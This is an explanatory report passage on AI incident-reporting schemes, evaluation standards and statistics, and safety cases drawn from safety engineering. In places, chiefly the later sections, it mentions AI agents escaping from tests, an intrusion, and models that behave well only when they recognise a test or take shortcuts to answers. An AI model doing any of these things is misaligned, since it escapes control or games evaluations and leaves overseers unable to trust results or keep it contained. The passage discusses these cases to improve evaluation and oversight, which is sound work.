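CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* gives a typical example. Its author, Gabriel Accascina, once flew through the edge of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instructions, so he thought he had permission to enter when he had been told to stay out. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding in heavier traffic could have led to a collision.

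This success is not easy to repeat elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of the 800 US railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part.

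Pilots have a strong reason to report violations in exchange for immunity because controllers can often see a violation on radar. Suppose a violation carries a $10,000 penalty. If the authority has a 30% chance of discovering it without a report, immunity is worth about $3,000 to the pilot. If the chance is only 1%, immunity is worth $100, which may not justify the trouble of writing the report. An AI company often holds the only record of what its model did, so immunity would probably give it less reason to report than it gives a pilot.

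The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. The FAA's immunity mainly protects individuals who could lose their licences. AI engineers are not licensed but may fear losing their jobs, so protection from being fired would probably matter more to them.

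### Who would receive reports under SAFE?

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the alliance proposal that the Linux Foundation opened for comment in August 2026, mainly concerns AI security incidents. According to CircleID, participating organisations would be at the centre of the system, while governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

Accascina thinks the comparison with aviation is sound but that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. He worries that a company could treat damage to its reputation as a safety reason for keeping an incident secret. He proposes keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that expire after a set time. The company could correct mistakes or warn of specific dangers, but it would not alone decide what to publish.

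He also wants public institutions involved before SAFE's pilot phase ends, because by then its members will have settled the categories and procedures. He compares this with ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names and addresses. It began with an American government paper in 1998, and he argues that it did not gain the international legitimacy it needed until 2016. Büthe and Mattli's research on standards bodies supports his concern, since they found that latecomers have little influence.

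Legal protection is a harder problem. A reader of Accascina's article doubted that legislators would give AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests. Accascina accepted the point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record. Its members could promise one another confidentiality, but a private agreement cannot stop a regulator from fining a company or a court from ordering it to hand over its reports.

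In the United States, NIST's role is closer to NASA's. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, and they can already report control incidents and near misses to its AI centre under the October 2026 practices. But voluntary practices can't protect a company from a state attorney general. The NSA would receive the same kinds of reports, and foreign companies might be reluctant to report to an intelligence agency.

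### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) studies reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system along seven dimensions, which also show how much Article 73 differs from the aviation model.

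| Dimension | AI Act, Article 73 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Early warning and accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Providers, to a regulator | Aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Actual harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
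| Anonymity | The regulator knows the provider | NASA removes the reporter's identity |
| What happens afterwards | Investigation and corrective action | Public database and bulletins |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. A company is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an authority that can fine it for that mistake. The Commission nevertheless lists both goals for Article 73. It could still get useful reports of deaths and major disruptions, but companies probably won't volunteer much about near misses.

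There is some evidence that compulsory reporting works. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to a state attorney general. Companies may have become more careful, although the study could not confirm this. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used this loophole to avoid reporting breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. If AI rules are vague about which incidents must be reported, companies could avoid reporting in a similar way.

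But compulsory reports leave out most of the incidents people could learn from. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a law that covers only major harm would have missed more than 99% of them.

Dixon and Frase, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in 2024 for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Companies would have to report serious incidents, companies and employees could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report harm that a company had missed or concealed. In 2025, CSET proposed standard components for these reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these components include the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. The proposal also treats near misses as incidents.

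In the earlier hospital example, the three injuries would go to the mandatory system if they were serious enough, and the 30 near misses and ten dangerous conditions would go to the voluntary one. Patients could also report injuries that staff had not connected with the software. This combination fits AI better than copying either medicine or aviation alone, because people outside the company often know about harms that its logs don't show.

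The public channel would not be enough on its own, however. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. People harmed by a chatbot would probably also complain first to the company whose name they see on the screen. That company may have built its service on another developer's model, so it would need a duty to pass serious complaints on.

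More reporting channels also mean more paperwork. At least 22 US federal agencies have a combined 45 cyber-incident reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point, then forwards each one to the right agency. A similar center for AI could reduce the paperwork for mandatory reports, but it would have to keep voluntary reports away from regulators, or companies would have little reason to send them.

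## How do software testing and measurement science shape AI evaluation standards?

Incident reports describe harm after a system is in service, while evaluation is meant to find problems earlier. The people writing AI evaluation standards have borrowed from software testing, which has procedures for finding faults in a program, and from measurement science, which has ways to judge how far to trust a measurement. ISO and IEC have relied mainly on software testing, and NIST mainly on measurement science.

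### What the ISO specification inherits

The ISO/IEC subcommittees for AI (SC 42) and software engineering (SC 7) jointly prepared TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). Of its 46 defined terms, 44 come from earlier standards. For example, it defines risk as the combination of a negative event's probability and severity, which is the definition used in safety engineering rather than the one in ISO 31000.

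The specification's two normative references are Part 2 (test processes) and Part 3 (test documentation) of the software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Anyone testing an AI system under the specification "shall" follow both. Neither reference is dated, so a new edition of either part automatically changes the requirements for AI. Part 4, which covers test design techniques, is not a normative reference, so a company has more freedom in designing its tests than in organising and recording them.

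The team first lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, ranks the problems, and chooses a test for those that testing can address. It then fits the tests into the system's life cycle. Ordinary software goes through unit testing of small pieces of code, integration testing of pieces that work together, system testing, and acceptance testing with users. The specification adds two levels between unit and integration testing, one for data quality and one for the model.

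The bank's testers would first check the code that prepares applications for the loan model. They would then check whether the training records cover every district properly and whether the model's decisions are accurate and fair, before connecting it to the bank's other software. They would repeat the model tests once it was in use, because applicants' circumstances change, which can make the model less accurate even if nobody alters it.

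This sequence suits a bank that trains its own model. A bank that rents a language model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't do much of the data testing itself.

### One technique on two kinds of software

In equivalence partitioning, one of the techniques the specification names, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tries at least one input from each group. If a bank's online form accepts applicants aged 18 to 75, the groups are under 18, 18 to 75, and over 75. The tester might enter 10, 40 and 90. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, so a related technique, boundary value analysis, adds 17, 18, 75 and 76. The tester knows the right result of all seven tests before running them.

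If the bank adds a chatbot that explains why the bank refused a loan, the tester can still divide the questions into groups, for example by language or by the reason for the refusal. But many different replies to "Why did you turn me down?" would be acceptable, so the tester can't write down one correct output in advance. A good reply to one question about income also doesn't show that the chatbot will handle a differently worded one. Even its replies to the same question may vary in quality from one time to the next.

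Testers call the source of the correct answer a test oracle. When they don't have one, they can sometimes check how two answers relate to each other, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, they could ask a chatbot twice why an application was refused, changing only the customer's name. If it gives different reasons, something is wrong, even though nobody has decided what the ideal reply would be.

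Another option is to have people or a second language model grade the replies against a rubric, a list of what a good reply must contain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking an AI judge against human graders on a representative sample. If the judge passes 10% of bad replies and fails 5% of good ones, a chatbot whose replies are good 80% of the time would score 78%, and one whose replies are good 60% of the time would score 61%. The measured gap would be 17 points instead of the real 20, and asking more questions would not correct the error.

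Even a model with a simple yes-or-no output may lack a reliable oracle. The specification calls an example's label its "ground truth", but notes that the label may not match the real world. For example, if a clerk mistakenly recorded a customer as a defaulter, a loan model that repeats the mistake passes the test.

### The petition against ISO 29119

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing series was controversial long before anyone applied it to AI. Stuart Reid led the working group that wrote it, and the first parts appeared in 2013. *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards* (Reid, 2013) described standards as guidelines that are compulsory only if a person or organisation mandates them. The series' promoters also told companies they would be adopting the "only internationally-recognised and agreed standards for software testing", according to InfoQ (2014).

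Many testers objected to the ISO 29119 series of software testing standards. In 2014 James Christie criticised it in a talk at CAST, a testing conference, and some of his audience responded with a petition to stop it. DevelopSense, a testing consultancy's website, supported the petition and called the series an overstructured process model with a great deal of paperwork and very little about actual testing. The petition's supporters also wanted their opposition on record in case a lawyer or auditor later asked why they had not followed an internationally agreed standard. Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* expressed doubt that signing would do much good, but also fear that other ways of testing would come to look unprofessional if people accepted the standard as good practice.

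The petition also challenged the claim of consensus. DevelopSense pointed out that ISO's own rules require consensus. Reid replied on 8 September 2014 that big business was not in control. He said the seven editors who did most of the work came from a government department, a charity, a university and three testing consultancies, and that one was semi-retired. DevelopSense answered that he had misunderstood the objection. Reid's list makes control by large companies less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the editors had a commercial interest, because testing consultancies can earn money by advising clients on a standard.

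Banks, a member of the British panel that followed the project, argued in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* that the petitioners would achieve more by taking their objections to their national standards bodies. He was right under ISO's rules, because only national members vote. But a working tester who disliked the draft would have had to join a national committee and probably stay for years. Even Professional Tester, in an article hostile to the petition, *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014), suspected that too many committees had "badly mauled" the text.

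The petition failed, and eleven years later the disputed 29119 series became the base of the AI specification, TS 42119-2. A company that wants to follow TS 42119-2 must also follow 29119, including the process and documentation parts that the petitioners disliked most. Reid's point that nobody has to follow 29119 therefore no longer helps such a company.

However, their objection is weaker for AI than it was for ordinary software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to keep extensive records, including the model version, the company that served it, every setting they tried and the full logs. Without these, a second laboratory has little chance of repeating the test. But these records describe what happened in the test, whereas much of the 29119 paperwork consists of plans and status reports.

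The committees could have listed 29119 as background reading and asked directly for the records that AI tests need. The objections were already public, so the committees can't be excused for not knowing about them. But a critic who calls the choice a fixable mistake would still have to show that the burden of the extra paperwork outweighs its benefits. Large companies that already use 29119 may have almost no extra work to do.

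### How much does a benchmark score tell you?

Measurement scientists assess a test's repeatability, uncertainty and validity separately. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people repeat the test under the same conditions. Uncertainty is the range of values the result reasonably supports. Validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Take a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, with 200 items. A model answers 160 correctly, or 80%. The usual standard error is:

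√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. To make it half as wide, the evaluator would need 800 questions.

If a second model scores 85% on the same questions, it may not be better. If the two results are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 7.4 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. The evaluator can reduce that margin by comparing the models' answers question by question. If the models differ on only 18 questions and the second model is right on 14 of them, the margin falls to 4.1 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

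The right interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two hypothetical models that both score 80% on a 200-question test show why the distinction matters. Model A always fails the same 40 questions and passes the rest, while Model B has an 80% chance of passing each question on every attempt.

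| Margin of error around 80% | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | None | ±5.5 points |
| Benchmark accuracy, ten runs | None | ±1.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy, one run | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Generalized accuracy, ten runs | ±5.5 points | ±1.8 points |

Model A gets the same score every time, but an evaluator can't learn how it would do on other questions by rerunning the test. That would take new questions, whereas for Model B repeating the old ones is enough. An evaluator who runs the benchmark once can't tell which kind of model they are testing.

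Real models show both patterns. NIST found that a set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. On the tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the logical arguments, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

NIST separated these effects with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This method often gives narrower intervals than a simple average but requires more assumptions. NIST tried it on 22 language models and found that, for one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which ones were hard for the models.

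None of these intervals addresses validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. DualChem, a benchmark by the company Scale AI and NIST's AI centre, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale researcher said the team wanted to study how much "uplift", or extra ability, a novice could get from a model. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error is only about 4 points, but the score doesn't measure what a novice could do with the models' answers. Measuring uplift directly would mean giving the same task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without.

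### NIST's guidance and hidden tests

NIST calls this work TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. A bank's chatbot could pass verification by replying within two seconds, as specified, but fail validation because customers can't understand the replies.

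In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, but NIST also wants it to help organisations that buy AI. According to NIST, an earlier outline for a broader standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), one of its "zero drafts", was meant to work alongside the ISO and IEC testing standards.

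Two later drafts cover tests that a standard benchmark can't replace. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, which NIST calls a "TEVV-Athlon", for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. In November NIST also asked for comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers the problem that DualChem only partly addresses.

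NIST has also started running tests itself on data that developers cannot see. If a model's training data included the test questions, a problem evaluators call contamination, its score may reflect memorised answers. In AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, outside organisations give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models for NIST to test on it. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's score with a measure of its uncertainty. NIST has long taken a similar approach to face recognition software, testing it on images that the vendors do not have.

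NIST's AI evaluation programme has started small, with three tests and results from a single model, but NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks. The first tests involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Language tasks will come later, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to participate.

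Withholding the data also makes the test harder to check. The international network advises evaluators to read a benchmark's questions where possible, because questions can be ambiguous and answer keys can be wrong. Outsiders can't do this with AITE and have to rely on NIST and the organisation that supplied the data. For tests that influence important decisions, withholding the data is probably still justified, provided that NIST lets independent reviewers inspect the questions in confidence.

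### Could a frontier-model evaluator become an accredited laboratory?

Buyers of other kinds of test results often look for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, sends assessors to check whether a laboratory can carry out particular tests properly. The accreditation covers only those tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't use it to vouch for its noise measurements.

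Laboratories can be accredited to test software. NIST's accreditation programme, for example, already covers laboratories that test encryption products. But those laboratories check products against detailed published requirements, while a team testing a frontier model, one of the most capable available, may have to invent its own test.

| What ISO/IEC 17025 requires | Could a frontier-model evaluator do it? |
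|---|---|
| Impartiality | Yes, but it must manage its dependence on developers for access and perhaps money |
| Trained staff and records that allow a repeat test | Yes |
| Evidence that the method suits its purpose | Yes for questions with clear answers, but difficult for predictions of real-world harm |
| An estimate of uncertainty | Partly, because sampling error is easy to calculate but the effect of poor prompts is not |
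| Results traceable to an accepted reference | Only by using an agreed method, since capability has no unit like the metre |
| Monitoring against other laboratories' results, where possible | Yes, if both can test the same version of the model |

Two laboratories can compare results more easily on a water sample than on an AI model. Water laboratories can divide one sample between them, but AI evaluators usually reach a model through a company's servers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the same model can perform differently depending on who serves it and with what settings. For a comparison, the developer would need to keep one version unchanged while both laboratories tested it.

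The uncertainty in a model's score is difficult to estimate because the score depends on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the model's abilities, a process called capability elicitation. If the model fails a problem it could solve with a better prompt, the score is too low, and no formula based on the number of questions can account for this error. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, or find a shortcut such as looking up the answers online.

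A well-run evaluator could probably get accreditation for a fixed benchmark with clear answers. It would have much more trouble with an open-ended test of whether an agent might deceive its operator. Buyers could also misread the certificate. A developer could include an accredited score in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, but accreditation would show only that the laboratory ran the test competently, not that the score predicts harm.

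### How benchmarks and tools become unofficial standards

MLCommons, a benchmarking group that has a liaison with SC 42, publishes benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software and for the safety of AI models. It reports that TS 42119-2 and TS 42119-3 (on verification and validation) cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons also took part in the subcommittee's technical work and attended a plenary meeting in Sydney.

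The citations do not oblige anyone to use MLCommons's benchmarks, since the only normative references in TS 42119-2 are the two parts of 29119. They may still encourage their use, because a company looking for an acceptable benchmark will find one named in an international standard and have little reason to look further. DiMaggio and Powell expected this kind of imitation. MLCommons is also contributing to TS 42119-8, on evaluating generative AI, which it says will address what makes a benchmark useful. It has relevant experience, but people will presumably use that standard to judge MLCommons's own benchmarks, among others.

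Government AI institutes influence evaluation practice without going through ISO. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 it published a guide for independent evaluators that builds largely on NIST's AI 800-2 and links to the initial public draft. So NIST's first draft was shaping international practice within six months of its release, which fits Büthe and Mattli's finding about the advantage of moving early.

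The network also recommends Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both include many ready-made benchmarks and handle the questioning, scoring and record-keeping. Using the same software makes results easier to repeat and avoids mistakes in homemade code. But many evaluators may use the same default settings without choosing them, and one scoring error could affect them all. These defaults can become common practice without a committee vote. Inspect is also free, while the 34-page TS 42119-2 costs 159 Swiss francs in ISO/IEC's catalogue.

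Habits that don't suit every case can spread in the same way. The network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This separation is sound, because an evaluator who adjusts prompts on the final questions will get an inflated score. But on a 200-item benchmark, it leaves only 40 to 60 questions for the score. With 50 questions and a score of 80%, the margin of error is 11 points either way, twice as wide as with all 200. The network explains in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. If an evaluator copies the percentages into a procedure without the footnote, the tests will be less informative than they could be.

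The network also acknowledges that once evaluators decide to automate their grading, they may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. A chatbot's factual accuracy is easier to grade than whether it gradually makes a lonely user more dependent on it, so shared software could produce many comparable results on accuracy and few on dependence.

### Slow standards and short-lived benchmarks

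A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. If two models answer 194 and 196 of the 200 questions correctly, a couple of errors in the answer key could account for the gap. A difficult benchmark can become saturated within about a year. Keeping the questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but it doesn't stop the questions from becoming too easy.

Formal standards can't keep up with how quickly AI benchmarks become outdated. According to ISO/IEC, voting on the final draft of TS 42119-2 opened on 9 June 2025 and publication followed in November, so the last steps alone took about five months. ISO has normally reviewed Technical Specifications after three years. If the committee had required a particular benchmark, companies could have had to keep running it for most of that time even though it was useless for comparing leading models.

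The committee avoided this by standardising the procedure and leaving the choice of benchmark to the tester. But two developers can then follow the specification and publish scores that nobody can compare, and each can pick the benchmark on which its own model does best.

Measurement rules should last longer than benchmarks. The formula for the 200-item interval will still be useful when all of today's questions are too easy, as will requirements to record the model version and keep the final questions separate. A formal standard could fix these rules and refer to a list of current benchmarks that another organisation updates every few months. That organisation would need a public rule for retiring saturated benchmarks, and preferably no benchmarks of its own on the list. This would rule out MLCommons, although it is one of the organisations best equipped to do the work.

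## What does safety engineering contribute, and where do its methods stop working?

Even with a reliable benchmark score, someone has to decide whether an AI system is good enough to treat drinking water or steer a car. Safety engineers have made decisions like this about chemical plants, railways and aircraft for decades, and AI standards and company policies now borrow two of their methods, functional safety and safety cases. Functional safety limits how often a protective function may fail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

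### How functional safety works

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Committees have derived more specialised standards from it, such as the machinery standards that *AI at work* (2021) describes.

Safety engineering starts with hazard analysis: engineers list what could cause harm and estimate how likely and how serious that harm would be. They first try to design each hazard out. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, describes eliminating hazards through design as of primary importance and functional safety as only one method among several. If a hazard remains, engineers can add a safety function, a specific action that keeps the risk at an accepted level.

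In a water treatment plant, for example, a pump might add too much chlorine. A smaller pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose would remove the hazard. If the plant needs the larger pump, it can fit a sensor that shuts a valve when the chlorine level gets too high. Engineers then specify what this safety function must do, such as close the valve within ten seconds, and how reliably.

IEC 61508 grades reliability in four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). Each level has a range for the probability that a function that acts only occasionally will fail when needed, according to the online reference *IEC 61508 SIL Levels*. The typical risk reductions come from Analog Devices' *Safety Matters*.

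| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Typical risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times |

If the pump would overdose once every two years without protection, and the plant accepts one overdose every 1,000 years, the valve may fail to stop at most one overdose in 500, which puts it in SIL 2. For functions that work continuously, the standard uses failures per hour instead.

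These figures suit parts that wear out. A valve can stick at any time, and records from thousands of similar valves show how often that happens. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in writing or specifying it, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. For software, the standard therefore mainly requires careful development methods, which get stricter at higher integrity levels. ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, does the same. It marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the integrity level (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017). So even for ordinary software, a high integrity level is better evidence of careful work than of a measured failure rate.

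### What may an AI component do?

At first, the AI committees left safety to older equipment. According to *AI at work*, their 2020 report on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028, only pointed to classic safety functions such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches into it. SC 42 then started work on functional safety itself, and in January 2024 it published TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report covers three uses of AI:

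- **Inside the safety function:** a model reads several sensors and decides when to shut the chlorine valve.
- **In equipment that a safety function protects:** a model sets the dose, and an ordinary sensor and valve stop an overdose.
- **In design work:** engineers use a model to help develop the valve's control software.

The ordinary valve is the easiest arrangement to justify, because its failure rate doesn't depend on how good the model is. Engineers can assume the model will make mistakes and work out how often the valve must catch them. But this only works if a simple device can detect the hazard, as a sensor does with chlorine, and no such device can detect whether a chatbot's advice will harm someone.

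TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. The TS 22440 series will set requirements in Part 1, give guidance in Part 2 and provide examples in Part 3. For Part 2, BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists the same three uses. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page says Part 1 is for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The series was still in progress in spring 2026, and comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April.

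For road vehicles, ISO published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It allows machine learning in safety-related functions but calls for manufacturers to address errors that occur when nothing has broken. A camera system may work exactly as designed and still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, perhaps because its training images included few people in dark coats. Data therefore needs the sort of scrutiny that code gets in ordinary software. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a six-part ISO/IEC series on data quality for this reason.

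### How much can failure-free tests prove?

An engineer can trigger the chlorine function repeatedly and count how often it fails. If it never fails, there is still a limit to what the result proves. Call the true failure probability *p*. The chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

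Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the function fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the minimum requirement for SIL 4, takes about 30,000 failure-free tests. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

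Although 30,000 tests is a lot for a valve, a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and might finish that many short tests in an afternoon. It is harder to satisfy the formula's two assumptions. The tests must be independent, so that each provides new information, and representative, so that they resemble real use in the right proportions.

Tests are not independent when they are variations of one another. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 harmful requests and has software reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 30,000 tests contain only 300 separate pieces of information, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. If every test passes, the evaluator can't detect this problem from the results, because there is no pattern of failures to show which tests are related.

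Representative tests are even harder to design, because nobody knows everything people will do with a general-purpose model. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first and then comply as the user gradually changes the context. If 5% of real conversations are long and the model fails in 1 in 50 of those, it fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations overall. This is ten times the rate of 1 in 10,000 that tests without long conversations seemed to rule out.

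Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs that cause failures and then reuse them. A prompt too rare to appear in 30,000 random tests can become common within a day if somebody posts it online. The developer may also update the model before anyone finishes studying the old version, and the formula provides no basis for applying the old version's clean results to the new one.

The calculation is most misleading when a model can recognise tests. Suppose it behaves well whenever it notices a test, and it notices 99% of them. Then only 300 of the 30,000 tests provide evidence about ordinary use, and the bound is again 1%, though an evaluator who didn't know this would still report 1 in 10,000. The engineers who developed these methods had no reason to allow for this, because faulty valves don't work better during inspections.

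Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might be too high. The chlorine valve has to act once every two years, but a chatbot with a million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure, so the formula can't determine it.

### What goes into a safety case?

A safety case combines test results with other evidence, such as how the engineers designed the system and who checks its work. Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and regulations of 1992 made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations. Regulations of 1994 required them from railway operators. The regulator sets a goal and lets the operator argue how it will meet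 it, because fixed rules might not suit a particular plant.

Take the earlier example of a hospital that uses AI to draft prescriptions. Its main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for adult patients if a pharmacist approves every draft. Three smaller claims support this one:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system rarely suggests a dangerous dose | The test cases came from the hospital's own wards, so they resemble future ones | 3,000 test cases with no dangerous dose |
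| Ordinary software blocks doses above a fixed maximum | The maximum comes from a table, not from the AI system | A test of every drug in the table |
| Pharmacists catch most other errors | They see the patient's records and know that drafts can be wrong | A trial in which pharmacists caught 190 of 200 planted errors |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, which gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1 in 1,000 drafts could contain a dangerous dose. The pharmacists missed 5% of the planted errors, so up to about 1 in 20,000 prescriptions could harm someone if the software check caught nothing. This estimate assumes that pharmacists catch the AI system's errors as often as they caught the planted ones. The real figure could be much higher if the system's mistakes look more plausible, or if pharmacists stop checking carefully after months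 of good drafts.

The hospital then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British law generally requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the next one would take money, time or effort grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a second check on blood thinners took a few hours a week and prevented half of the serious overdoses, the hospital would have to add it, whatever the overall failure rate.

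Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP could help with AI catastrophes, for which a normal risk assessment breaks down. If the possible harm is effectively infinite, even a tiny probability produces an infinite risk. It is hard to see how ALARP solves this, because no precaution, including never using the system, would be disproportionate to an infinite harm. Before applying ALARP, a developer would have to put a finite limit on the harm or agree with a regulator on a probability low enough to ignore.

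### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for arguing that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could argue that the system isn't capable of causing one, that controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy.

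The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases one of its research topics in 2024. Its researchers have since drafted an argument that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and another that a developer can safely use a model it doesn't trust by controlling what the model does. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, without making them compulsory itself.

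Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, think this work borrows the name of the safety case but leaves out much of the method. In one part of AISI's cyber argument, they found test evidence attached directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. This gap matters because someone has to argue that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability.

Their larger complaint is that most AI safety cases only argue about whether to release a finished model, whereas an aircraft manufacturer's case covers design, construction, testing, use and retirement. Engineers don't consider an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash during tests. In a case that covered a model's whole life, the developer would also explain what it left out of the training data and how it will respond to problems after release.

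The Hugging Face intrusion supports this complaint. It happened before any decision to release the agents, so a safety case about release would have come too late.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI cases might not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The documentation would cover three kinds of safeguard:

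- **Training:** reviewers remove tasks that reward cheating, and the company tracks whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking.
- **Containment:** attackers working for the company try to break out of the test environment so that engineers can close the gaps.
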